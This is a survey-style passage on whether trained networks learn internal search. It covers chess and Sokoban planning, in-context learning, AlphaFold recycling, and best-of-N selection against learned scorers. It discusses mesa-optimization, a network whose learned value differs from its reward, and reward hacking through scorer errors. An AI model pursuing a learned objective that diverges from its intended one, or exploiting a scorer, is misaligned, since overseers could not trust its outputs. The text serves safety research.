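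The improvement is small even in theory. For n variables, the exponent in the running time shrinks from n to about n × log log n / √(log n). Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, show that many of the old lower bounds hold almost unchanged under a weaker hypothesis from 1990, which also has a counting version. In practice there is no improvement. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every combination unless the formula has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses. It would therefore still try every combination for the lawn with three hundred possible causes.

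## Evidence that trained networks learn to search

The theorems above show which computations a network can perform, but not which ones training produces. Researchers have looked for learned search directly, mostly in game-playing networks, because they know what a plan in a game should look like.

Researchers use two main tools to look for learned search, probes and interventions. A probe is a small classifier trained to read one fact from a network's activations, such as where a piece will move two turns later. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the fact, but the network might not use it. An intervention tests whether the network uses it by changing some activations during a forward pass and measuring how the output changes.

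### Look-ahead in a chess network

The chess engine Leela normally combines a network with a tree search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search. In one forward pass through 15 layers, the network reads a board and returns a probability for every legal move. It plays well enough this way to earn a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. The network is a transformer whose tokens are the 64 squares, so the researchers could look for information about a future move at the square where that move ends.

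"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" started with 900,000 chess puzzles and discarded those that a weaker version of Leela could solve and those that Leela itself got wrong, which left about 22,500 hard puzzles. In one of them, White gives up a knight on g6, a pawn captures it, and a white rook then delivers checkmate on h4. The knight move only makes sense because of the rook move, so a network that looks ahead should use information about h4 when it chooses the knight move.

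To test this, Jenner and colleagues made a small change to each board that affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then copied activations from the altered board into the run on the original board, one square at a time. In other tests, they blocked attention between particular squares. The table counts each player's turn as one move, so the rook move is the third.

| Intervention | Fall in the log-odds of the correct first move | A 50% probability would become |
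|---|---|---|
| Replace activations at the third move's destination, layer 10 | 1.88 on average | 13% |
| Replace activations at the most influential unrelated square, layer 10 | 0.55 on average | 37% |
| Block one attention link from the third move's destination to the first's | More than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles | Under 18% |
| Block attention that carries the consequences of the third move | At least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles | 18% or less |

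The third row is the most striking because that link is only one of about 1.5 million attention weights. A probe also predicted the destination of the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

These results show that information about a later move affects the choice of the first one, but Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares several lines of play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) tested this on 609 puzzles in which the network gave each of two first moves a probability of about one half. Disrupting the third move of one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line, as expected if it compares the two. Cruz also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, though the seventh was barely detectable.

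The strongest alternative to search as an explanation is sophisticated pattern matching. The network could have memorized many familiar combinations, such as a sacrifice followed by mate, along with the squares that matter in each. In support of this explanation, Cruz found that the important attention link responds to particular patterns of captures and behaves differently when checkmate is near. But it also handles the same pattern when it occurs later in the line, so it is more general than a list of memorized openings to a combination. Cruz concludes that the experiments cannot determine which explanation is correct.

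Even when look-ahead works, it may not determine the network's move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, converted the activations after each layer into a move, as if the network had stopped there. On 8,648 hard puzzles, an earlier layer ranked the right move first but the final output did not. The network still showed signs of look-ahead on these puzzles, and a probe could identify the third move with up to 79% accuracy.

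The late layers had replaced the winning move with a safer one. About 87% of these puzzles involve a sacrifice, and in 68% the network chose a quiet move instead. When the researchers adjusted the activations to put less weight on the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong. Caution usually helps in chess, and the last layer as a whole raises the network's rating in an internal tournament from 1670 to 2268.

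Sandmann and colleagues also checked whether the training targets favoured the cautious move. They ran the tree search that supplies those targets, and on average it gave 93% of its visits to the correct move. The training objective therefore favoured the sacrifice, but such positions had probably never come up in training, so the network's habit of playing cautiously had gone uncorrected. An auditor cannot forecast a predictor's answers just by finding a search inside it, because a simple learned tendency can override the search on unusual questions.

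### Plans in networks that play Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. Several teams have studied a network for this game that applies three layers three times before each move, for nine layers of sequential computation. It keeps its hidden state from one move to the next. It learned by trial and error from rewards, without a built-in planning procedure or model of the game.

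Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to predict, for every square, which way the network would next push a box off it. Together the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. To test whether the network used these routes, they built levels with a short and a long route and edited the activations to mark the short route as unused. Editing the third layer made the player walk the long way in 98.8% of attempts and push a box the long way in 80.6%. Edits of similar size in random directions succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1% of attempts, respectively.

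Those levels were simple and handmade. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, used hard standard levels, where their edits changed a box's direction as intended in 49% of cases. This rose to 82.5% when they counted success in any direction that did not obviously ruin the level. Their probe predicted at least 90% of box movements 50 steps ahead.

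**Extra thinking steps.** Both teams showed the network the opening board several times before letting it move. In the 2024 study, six such steps raised the success rate by 4.7%, but with more than sixteen it declined slightly. On the levels the network solved only with the extra steps, it pushed the first box onto a target about four moves too early without them. Bush and colleagues gave the network five steps, which amount to 15 more passes through its layers, and the plan became more accurate over those passes. The plans and the ability to benefit from extra steps emerged together during training.

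The network had also learned to give itself thinking time. At the start of a level it sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, even though each move lowered its score by 0.1 points. Taufeeque and colleagues found that its plan improved 60% faster per step during these circles than at comparable times. Giving the network six thinking steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early circles. When the researchers retrained it with the option to stand still for a smaller penalty, it did that instead of much of the walking.

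Because its hidden state carried over between moves, the network could spread one calculation over several of them. It learned to do so in training because the benefit of better plans outweighed the penalty. This weakens the case for relying on a fixed budget per answer. Scientist AI's rule against memory between queries would prevent a network from spreading a calculation across queries, but not across the steps of a refinement loop.

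In 2024 the Taufeeque team leaned towards the view, with low confidence, that the network refines a single plan by rules of thumb rather than searching. They could not find any values that the network attached to competing plans, and the levels that benefited from thinking time were not the ones on which a standard search program had to examine the most positions. In a stress test on long zigzag corridors, the network failed on every grid of 16 by 16 or larger, however many thinking steps it had.

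A later paper traced the calculation in the weights themselves. According to Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, it works roughly as follows:

1. The network marks possible pushes next to each box and each target.
2. With every pass, learned weights extend these marks by a few squares, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, until they meet.
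3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase it, so another path can take over.
4. Where two paths compete for the same box, the one with the stronger activation suppresses the other.

The network stores its plans in 59 of its 96 channels, each of which is a grid of numbers the size of the board. Erasing what those channels had stored from earlier steps cut the success rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Multiplying the weights that extend paths by 1.4 let the network solve a 40-by-40 level, though it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, which would be hard to explain if it had memorized routes. The network also uses rules of thumb, such as a bias that breaks ties between directions, but it generates alternatives and eliminates some of them, which is most of what people usually mean by search.

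### Learning from examples within a forward pass

The von Oswald experiments described earlier used sequences. An older experiment isolates the mechanism more clearly. von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, gave a transformer pairs of inputs and outputs from an unknown linear rule, followed by a new input whose output it had to predict. Suppose the rule has one weight w, which starts at zero. One step of gradient descent on the squared error, with step size η and N examples, gives this prediction for a new input x:

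prediction = (η / N) × Σ yᵢ × (xᵢ × x)

A simplified attention layer can also compute this. It compares the new input with each earlier one, multiplies each result by the matching output, and adds the products. With the examples (1, 2) and (−1, −2), a step size of 1 and a new input of 3, the prediction is (6 + 6)/2 = 6, which is correct for the rule y = 2x.

The researchers trained one such layer on random rules with ten inputs and ten examples each. Its error matched that of one gradient step with the best step size, including on inputs larger than those in training. After a correction for scale, averaging its weights with weights designed by hand to perform the step left the error unchanged, which is unusually direct evidence about which algorithm the layer learned.

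The evidence is weaker for deeper networks, because a flexible enough algorithm can match a network's outputs without being the one it runs. Networks with several layers did better than ordinary gradient descent with one step per layer. Gradient descent matched them only after the researchers added a transformation of the inputs and tuned its settings, which took ten additional parameters for five layers.

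Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, doubt that any of this explains language models, which also learn from examples in their input. Their main objections are:

- The small transformers trained on the very kind of task that researchers then tested. Language models learn from ordinary text, which rarely looks like a list of solved regression problems.
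- In a model the size of LLaMa-7B, the hand-designed solution would make more than 99.99% of the entries in two of the attention matrices zero. The real matrices are far denser. This objection is not decisive, because different matrices can have the same product and so do the same calculation.
- A gradient step that averages over all examples does not depend on their order, while a language model's answer does. Gradient descent that takes the examples one at a time also depends on order, so this argument excludes only the simplest version.

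Shen and colleagues also found that, in LLaMa-7B, learning from examples in the input changed the model's predictions differently from training on the same examples. They regard the equivalence of the two processes as an open hypothesis. The survey *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) reaches a similar view, reporting overwhelming evidence for learned optimization on simple tasks but very little investigation of complex ones.

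### Rhymes chosen in advance

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets one token at a time. After a first line ending in "grab it", activation patterns for "rabbit" and "habit" appeared before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" pattern, the model wrote a different line, ending in "habit". The model had therefore selected the final word early and chosen the words before it to fit.

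As the 2025 Sokoban paper points out, each such explanation holds only for the prompt under study. *What's the plan?* (2026) tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on rhymes and on questions with a known one-word answer. It requires evidence both that the model represents the goal word before reaching it and that earlier words lead towards it. For example, a model that will answer "umbrella" should write "an" rather than "a". The paper reports both kinds of evidence and finds mechanisms similar to those in Haiku.

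A hidden state can also contain rhyme information that the model doesn't use. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) therefore counts a hidden state as an active planning site only if replacing it with one from a couplet with a different rhyme redirects the ending.

Choosing an ending in advance is a modest form of planning. The model may just retrieve words that rhyme with "grab it" and write towards the most strongly activated one. That doesn't require evaluating where different lines would lead, so the rhyme studies are weaker evidence of search than the Sokoban work.

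### Which objective the search serves

In all these cases, the search or planning serves the task the network was trained on. Leela's look-ahead finds good chess moves, the Sokoban network's plans put boxes on targets, and the small transformers reduce prediction error. None of these studies found a network searching for ways to achieve an unrelated aim.

The Sokoban network comes closest to having an objective that differs from its training objective. Its reward included a penalty for every step, so a shorter route gave a higher reward. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the values in the network's plans ignore length. The network usually takes the shorter route only because the two ends of a short path meet sooner, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer one. They call the network a mesa-optimizer, in the sense defined earlier, with a learned value that differs from its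 reward in a benign way.

That description is reasonable, but the difference is in how the network ranks solutions to the same puzzle, and it is much smaller than the difference between seeking doors and seeking red objects in the maze example. It still confirms one part of the theory, that training can leave a network with a criterion that only tends to agree with the intended one. Ordinary play would not have revealed the discrepancy.

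### From game players to predictors

Unlike a system such as Scientist AI, the Sokoban network acted in a world, its updates depended on the results of its actions, and it kept a memory from move to move. Its habit of walking in circles depended on all three. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a Sokoban network without recurrence, so recurrence is not necessary for planning, but that network learned from reward too.

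Leela is a closer comparison than it seems. Jenner and colleagues note that the version they studied learned by supervised training on records of an earlier model's tree searches, so no update depended on the results of its own moves. It learned to predict which moves a strong search would favour, and it learned to look ahead because that improved its predictions. A network trained only to predict can therefore still learn to search, at least when it is predicting a planner's output. This supports the earlier concern that a network may learn to plan by predicting people.

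The result does not show that such a predictor would use its search to influence anything. Leela's training, like that of the move-rating network discussed earlier, rewarded accuracy rather than any outcome of a real game. Similarly, a language model writing a rhyme can use its earlier words to steer its later ones, but a network that returns one probability and then stops has no later output to influence.

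Look-ahead also helps more in chess and Sokoban than it does on most questions. Estimating the chance of rain or the effect of a drug may call for weighing evidence rather than following sequences of moves. Of the experiments here, only those on simple regression resemble statistical inference. No one knows how much search a large predictor would learn from a broad mixture of questions.

It would also be hard to find out, because the methods depend on knowing what to look for. Jenner and colleagues left out the puzzles that Leela failed, since without the correct line of play they would not have known which future moves to test for. The Sokoban teams could guess that a plan would consist of directions on a grid. Researchers have no such starting point for detecting a search with an unknown objective in a network that answers questions about the whole world, so the fact that nobody has found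 one is only weak evidence that none exists.

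## Recycling in AlphaFold and repeated passes in scientific prediction

AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind published in 2021, predicts a protein's shape from its sequence. Unlike the chess and Sokoban networks, it makes predictions about nature, and its designers built the loop themselves. After each pass, the network receives its own prediction as an extra input and runs again, so it refines the prediction iteratively without a stated score.

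A protein is a chain of amino acids, or residues, that folds into a particular shape. If each residue could take three positions, a chain of 100 would have about 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible shapes, too many to try. AlphaFold therefore also uses a multiple sequence alignment, a table of related proteins from other species. When two residues touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one tends to come with a compensating mutation in the other, so columns of the table that vary together suggest which residues touch.

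In 2020 AlphaFold 2 entered CASP14, a blind test on protein structures that were not yet public. Its median backbone error was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method.

### What goes back into the network

*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes a network with two stages. The first, the trunk, has 48 blocks that update two arrays of numbers, one for the aligned sequences and one, called the pair representation, for every pair of residues. The second, the structure module, starts with all residues at the same point and moves them into place.

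Hayduk (2026), in *The Annotated AlphaFold2*, a walkthrough with working code, sets out the recycling step:

1. On the first pass, the recycled inputs are all zero.
2. After the pass, the program keeps the pair representation, the row of the alignment array that belongs to the target protein, and the predicted position of one atom per residue.
3. It calculates the distance between every two of those atoms and sorts the distances into 15 bins.
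4. It rescales the two arrays, converts the bins into learned numbers, and adds all of this to the ordinary inputs of the next pass.

The standard setting is three recycles, or four passes. Each pass runs the same 48 blocks with the same weights, so the full computation goes through 192 blocks in sequence. The structure module starts every pass with all residues at a single point, so the previous structure influences the next one only through the recycled inputs.

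A person can read the recycled distances but not the two arrays. *A Graph Neural Network Approach to Automated Model Building in Cryo-EM Maps* (2022) describes a more transparent loop in a network that fits proteins into electron microscope data. The network passes only the positions and orientations of the residues from one round to the next and recalculates all hidden features, so a biologist can look at everything it carries over as a structure.

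### Training only the last pass

For each training batch, AlphaFold draws the number of passes at random, from one to four. It compares the final structure with the experimental one and computes gradients through the last pass only, treating the recycled inputs as fixed data. The semi-amortized method of Kim and colleagues instead computes gradients through every step.

Stopping the gradients saves memory because the program stores intermediate values for only one pass. An update needs 1.5 additional passes on average, all without gradients, and Jumper and colleagues describe the extra training time as minor. Any pass may be the last, so the network also has to learn to give a good answer on each one. The microscopy network trains the same way with one to three passes, which teaches it to leave correct positions roughly where they are.

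Hayduk suggests that the recycled arrays have to be useful both for the current structure and for the next pass. However, gradients are cut between passes, so no update directly rewards a pass for preparing something useful to a later one. Later passes only learn to use whatever they receive. By contrast, the Sokoban network's training rewarded early steps for their later benefits, and the network learned to use some moves for extra computation.

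### Easy and hard proteins

Jumper and colleagues measured what each component of AlphaFold contributes by training versions without that component and testing them on 87 protein domains from CASP14 and 2,261 other protein chains. They report that recycling improves accuracy markedly. According to Hayduk, removing recycling lowers accuracy on CASP14 by roughly 4 points on a 100-point scale that measures how many residues lie close to their true positions.

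Individual proteins vary widely around that average. Jumper and colleagues froze the trunk and trained a separate structure module for each of its 48 blocks, which gave them 192 intermediate structures per protein over four passes. For LmrP, a 408-residue protein, the network found the right fold for both domains within the first few blocks but took longer to determine how they pack together. For ORF8, a SARS-CoV-2 protein with only 106 residues, the network needed nearly its full depth, and the predicted structure changed several times.

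These intermediate structures are easier to interpret than most hidden states, but they are the output of trained probes. A structure module attached to an early block may do some of the folding itself, so the structures show what a trained module can recover from the trunk at that point.

In ESMFold, a similar predictor that uses a protein language model instead of an alignment, later passes barely change the hidden state for individual residues. *Structure, Not Sequence* (2026) compared this state across five passes. After the second pass, its cosine similarity to the final state was already at least 0.9998, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. The paper nevertheless credits the small remaining change with sharpening the features that matter for function. The comparison does not cover the pair representation, which may change more.

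### Running longer or stopping early

*ColabFold* (Mirdita, Schütze and colleagues, 2022) made AlphaFold 2 available in a faster version that lets users choose the number of recycles. Raising this number from 3 to 12 more than triples the number of passes. On the CASP14 proteins, it increased the average TM-score, a measure of structural similarity from 0 to 1, from about 0.887 to 0.898. The improvement came from proteins with few known relatives, whose alignments contain little information.

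Some later projects use more recycles. *Large-scale predictions of alternative protein conformations by AlphaFold2-based sequence association* refined its final predictions for proteins from the bacterium *E. coli* with 12 to 24 recycles and obtained higher pLDDT scores. pLDDT is the network's own estimate, from 0 to 100, of its local accuracy. It is fairly reliable on average, but a rise in pLDDT is weaker evidence of improvement than a comparison with experimental structures.

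ColabFold can also stop as soon as pLDDT reaches 85, skipping any remaining recycles and any of AlphaFold's five separately trained networks not yet run. On a sample of 50 proteins, average pLDDT was 88.78 with this rule and 89.75 for standard AlphaFold 2. With this rule and other time-saving measures, ColabFold predicted the structures of 1,762 proteins of a microbe in 48 hours on one graphics card.

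*Proteome-scale Deployment of Protein Structure Prediction Workflows on the Summit Supercomputer* (2022) uses a different rule, which stops recycling when the predicted distances between residues hardly change from one pass to the next. The maximum is 20 recycles, reduced for long proteins but never below 6. A structure can stop changing while it is still wrong, and this rule would then end recycling when a confidence threshold might not. *Operator Learning Meets Numerical Analysis* (2023) also treats recycling as an iterative numerical method, and tests up to 20 iterations.

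Both rules limit spare computation on easy proteins. A hidden process could delay stopping by keeping confidence low or keeping the predicted distances changing, but nothing in AlphaFold's training rewards that.

Newer designs still use recycling. *Emyx* (2026), which generates new proteins atom by atom, runs its trunk three times and feeds back hidden features and distances. Like AlphaFold 2, it is trained with a random number of recycles, and gradients flow through the last pass only. Its developers have not yet tested how much the number of passes matters.

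### Diffusion and random seeds in AlphaFold 3

*Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that also predicts how proteins bind to DNA, RNA, small molecules and ions. AlphaFold 3 still recycles the trunk but replaces the structure module with a diffusion module. In training, this module receives true atom positions with random noise added and learns to predict the originals. To make a prediction, it starts from pure noise and removes it in many steps. The early, noisy steps determine the overall arrangement, and the later ones determine the local chemistry.

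AlphaFold 2's intermediate structures are usable estimates, but most of those from AlphaFold 3's diffusion module are not. *Analyzing AlphaFold 3's Diffusion Trajectory* tracked how far the atoms violated physical constraints. The violations stayed high for much of the process and fell sharply near the end, partly because the program adds fresh noise along the way to explore more arrangements. Stopping halfway would therefore give a physically impossible molecule.

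Because the starting noise is random, each run gives a different structure. AlphaFold 3 normally generates 25 structures, five from each of five random seeds, and returns the one with the highest confidence. This is best-of-N sampling in which the network scores its own outputs. The network learns to estimate confidence by predicting the errors in complete structures, which are generated during training with fewer, larger diffusion steps and compared with experimental structures.

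In a test on small molecules bound to proteins, the designers added hand-written rules that divided a candidate's score by 100 if the molecule had the wrong handedness or overlapped with the protein. Even so, 4.4% of the predictions had the wrong handedness, presumably because none of the 25 candidates was better.

Antibodies show the largest gain from sampling. In *Protein complex prediction with AlphaFold-Multimer*, Evans, O'Neill and colleagues (2021) adapted AlphaFold 2 to complexes of several proteins and found that the adapted model generally could not predict how antibodies bind. The usual evolutionary evidence is scarce because an antibody and its target have not evolved together over millions of years.

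Abramson and colleagues tested AlphaFold 3 on antibody complexes that fell into 65 groups of similar interfaces. The share of correct top-ranked predictions kept rising as they increased the number of seeds from the usual 5 to 1,000. The overall increase was statistically significant (p ≈ 0.00002), as was the increase in the share of very accurate predictions (p ≈ 0.009). They did not generally see such a large benefit for other kinds of molecules.

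For antibodies, taking one diffusion sample per seed instead of five made no significant difference. Drawing more samples from the same trunk output therefore helped little, and the gain came from running the whole network again.

Accuracy also depends on recognizing the right structure among thousands of candidates. *ABAG-Rank* reports that AlphaFold's own confidence scores often fail to distinguish between candidate antibody complexes, and trains a separate network to rank them. In some cases where AlphaFold 3 seems to fail, it may have generated an accurate structure but ranked another one higher.

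### Has AlphaFold learned an energy function?

A protein tends to fold into the shape with the lowest free energy. A program could find that shape if it could calculate the energy of any shape and search for the lowest. Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022), in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, propose that AlphaFold 2 has learned to approximate this energy function. In their hypothesis, the alignment leads the network to roughly the right region, and the later layers then move downhill to the nearest low point. They compare those layers to an "unrolled optimizer", a fixed number of optimization steps laid out one after another, which would mean that AlphaFold performs optimization internally.

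To test whether the network can judge structures without the alignment, they withheld it and supplied a candidate structure, or decoy, through an input meant for the structures of related proteins. They hid the decoy's amino acids and most of its side chains so that the network could not infer the answer from them. They scored each decoy by multiplying together the network's two confidence estimates and the similarity between the decoy and the network's output. The test covered 133 proteins with thousands of decoys each.

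| Scorer | Average rank correlation with true quality | Average TM-score of its top choice |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | 0.925 | 0.933 |
| DeepAccNet, a network built to judge structures | 0.831 | 0.917 |
| Rosetta, an energy function designed by hand | 0.760 | 0.901 |

Without the alignment or a decoy, AlphaFold's predictions for these proteins averaged a TM-score of only 0.408. It could recognize good structures that it could not find on its own, so it probably had not memorized the answers. It also outperformed every competing scorer on the CASP14 decoys.

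Roney and Ovchinnikov then built an explicit search from two copies of AlphaFold. The first turned an arbitrary sequence into a candidate structure, and the second estimated how well that structure fit the real protein. They used gradient steps to change the first copy's input sequence in ways that raised the second copy's confidence. The search improved the TM-score by more than 0.1 for 50 of 123 proteins, compared with AlphaFold running three recycles without an alignment, though it sometimes got stuck on poor structures. Recycling apparently searches much more locally than the network's ability to score structures would allow.

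The experiments show that AlphaFold can score structures, but they are less conclusive about how it refines them. Its designers trained it to predict its own errors, so it might rate decoys well even if its layers never used that rating to improve a structure. Marino and colleagues ran a test on robots in which they replaced the objective. A similar test of AlphaFold would have to alter its supposed internal energy and check whether the structure changes accordingly.

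*Neural spectroscopy of AlphaFold2 reveals encoded protein conformational landscapes* (2026) weakens or smooths the weights in a chosen number of trunk blocks and examines how the predicted structure responds. The changes to the weights are deterministic, so differences between predictions reflect what the network has learned. The paper interprets these differences as traces of a learned landscape of protein shapes, whose quality varies between proteins. But altering weights across whole blocks affects many computations at once, so this method cannot isolate an energy function.

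Proteins that switch between two folds provide evidence that AlphaFold has not learned a full physical energy function. A network that had learned the physics should find both shapes, even for proteins it has not seen. *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization* attributes AlphaFold's successes with such proteins to memorized training structures.

The human protein cereblon is open on its own and closes when certain drugs bind to it, but AlphaFold 3 predicts the closed shape in both cases. Abramson and colleagues caution that running the model with many random seeds does not reproduce the range of shapes a protein takes in solution. The samples are therefore not draws from a posterior over those shapes, and when they agree, one shape can look more certain than it is.

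These findings are compatible. AlphaFold is trained to predict the structure most likely to appear in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of experimental results that usually shows a protein in one fixed shape. A network can learn to estimate how well a sequence fits such a structure, and memorize some structures, without learning the energy difference between two shapes the same protein actually takes.

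### A looping predictor without goals about the world

AlphaFold 2 is the clearest example so far of a network that loops, may well optimize internally, and shows no sign of pursuing anything beyond its prediction task. The objective that Roney and Ovchinnikov propose concerns how well a sequence fits a shape. On an easy protein like LmrP, the network reaches the right fold with most of its 192 blocks left, and the intermediate structures show it making small corrections in those blocks. This supports the earlier point that spare computation does not by itself create an incentive to use it for something else.

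AlphaFold's training explains much of this. The loss compares predicted structures with measured ones, and no training update depends on what a laboratory does with a prediction. AlphaFold also discards its recycled state after each protein, so nothing carries over to the next.

The separation is less strict between versions. AlphaFold 2 was trained partly on about 350,000 structures predicted by an earlier version of itself, after its designers filtered out low-confidence predictions. Biologists also use its predictions to interpret their measurements, then add the resulting structures to the archive used to train later predictors. In principle, an error in a prediction could influence the structures that later versions are trained to match. The measurements limit this influence, and there is no sign that AlphaFold exploits it, but a general predictor whose answers shape its later training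 data would have far more opportunity to do so.

AlphaFold's narrow domain makes it hard to say how much of its good behaviour comes from the training method. Its inputs are molecular sequences and structures, which contain nothing about people, computers or AlphaFold itself. They give it no examples of plans to imitate, and it has no way to represent a goal such as avoiding shutdown. Scientist AI, by contrast, would learn from text full of human plans.

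AlphaFold's target is also fixed, because publishing a predicted structure does not change how the protein folds. Experiments can settle most disputes about a structure, so a systematic bias would eventually show up as error. Comparing AlphaFold with the Sokoban network does not isolate the effect of the training method, because the two also differ in subject matter. A more informative test would use a looping network trained only for accuracy on questions about people and their decisions.

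## Choosing among sampled hypotheses with a learned scorer

AlphaFold 3 samples 25 structures and keeps the one with the highest confidence score. This is an example of best-of-N, which returns the candidate that a scorer rates highest. Drawing more candidates gives the network no extra sequential steps for planning. The search happens outside the network and maximizes the scorer's rating, and a learned scorer's rating only approximates what the designers wanted.

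### How far selection moves the output

Rank all the answers a network might give by score, and let u be the probability that a fresh draw scores no higher than a given answer. For a single draw, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The highest u among N draws has the density N × u^(N−1), and the KL divergence of this distribution from the original one is:

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

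That is about 1.84 nats for N = 16 and 5.91 nats for N = 1,000. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is an upper bound, although researchers had often treated it as exact. If a network has two equally likely answers, selection can at most double the probability of the better one, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula is nearly exact when the network rarely gives the same answer twice in N draws, as with long texts.

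Best-of-N makes no answer more than N times as likely as before. If the network gives some answer once in a million attempts, best-of-1,000 returns it at most once in a thousand. But low-scoring answers almost disappear. With N = 16, an answer from the lower half of the ranking is chosen only if all 16 samples fall there, which happens once in 65,536 times. The KL divergence in the opposite direction heavily penalizes such losses, so it can be much larger. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) bounds it by N − 1 − log N, which is 12.2 nats for N = 16.

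### Selecting the scorer's errors

Suppose each score is the sum of an answer's true quality and an error, and the two are independent standard normal variables. Because they have the same variance, on average half of the highest score is error. With 16 candidates, the highest score averages 2.50, of which 1.25 is quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general rule for normal variables, which is that quality's average share of the score equals the variance of quality divided by the total variance. If the error has three times the variance of quality, only a quarter of the highest score is quality on average.

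*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. If the errors are normally distributed, the top-scoring answer is still better than an average one, and it keeps improving as N grows.

Rare but very large errors do more damage. For example, a scorer might rate 999 of every 1,000 answers exactly right and overrate the other by a random amount so large that its true quality has no effect on whether it is chosen. The table shows the average true quality of the chosen answer, in standard deviations above an ordinary answer.

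| Candidates | Perfect scorer | Normal errors | Rare, very large errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.25 | 1.74 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

With 100 candidates or fewer, the scorer with rare errors looks better than the one with normal errors, but it fails completely at 10,000. Designers who compared the two only on small samples would therefore choose the scorer with rare errors.

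*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this result. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a value x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. If such errors are independent of quality, and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, then raising the score threshold for accepting answers eventually brings their average quality back to that of unselected answers. If the tail of the error instead falls faster than any exponential, average quality rises without limit as the threshold rises, provided that quality has no upper limit. The theorem covers selection above a threshold rather than best-of-N, but increasing N similarly raises the score an answer needs to be selected.

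Kwa and colleagues also examined the ratings of two open scorers and found them consistent with light tails. When they searched for token sequences that one scorer would overrate, they found only modestly higher ratings, on sequences that a language model would almost never write. These results are reassuring about how the two scorers rate ordinary samples. However, the theorem's favourable case assumes that errors are independent of quality, and they think this fails in practice.

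Quality can fall even with normally distributed scores if right and wrong answers have different spreads. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat selection as a contest between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, a few candidates help and many hurt. The two maxima draw level at roughly:

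N* = exp[(difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)]

When the means are one point apart and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.5, N* is about 7. If the second standard deviation is 1.25, N* is about 3,000. Yano and colleagues estimate N* without knowing which answers are right, by fitting two normal distributions to the scores and assuming that the distribution with the higher mean contains the right answers. This assumption would fail on a question where the scorer gives wrong answers higher scores on average.

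### Keeping one hypothesis or averaging over all of them

A perfect scorer would still leave a problem when the goal is a probability. Suppose three theories about tomorrow's weather have posterior weights of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and predict rain with probabilities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. The Bayesian answer averages over them:

0.40 × 0.9 + 0.35 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.42

Keeping only the highest-weighted theory gives a 0.9 probability of rain, although theories that make rain unlikely account for 60% of the posterior. If the posterior is right, reporting 0.9 instead of 0.42 adds 0.70 nats to the expected log loss.

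Drawing more samples makes this worse. If the network samples theories in proportion to their weights, the first theory has a 40% chance of appearing in a single draw, an 87% chance of appearing at least once in four draws, and a 99.97% chance in 16. Best-of-16 therefore outputs 0.9 almost every time.

Choosing the winner is also sensitive to small scoring errors. If the scorer overestimates the second theory's log-likelihood by 0.2, that theory wins and the forecast drops from 0.9 to 0.1, while the average forecast only moves from 0.42 to 0.40. Averaging does not protect against large errors, though. Overestimating the first theory's log-likelihood by 2 multiplies its weight by about 7.4 and raises the average to 0.77.

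The weights must also depend on how the network drew the candidates. If the network already proposes candidates in proportion to their posterior weights, a plain average over many draws approaches 0.42. Weighting the draws by the same posterior weights would count the evidence twice and give 0.47.

### Sampling methods that aim at the posterior

Several methods use a scorer without keeping only the winner. Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, write their common target for a language model as:

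π(y) ∝ p(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

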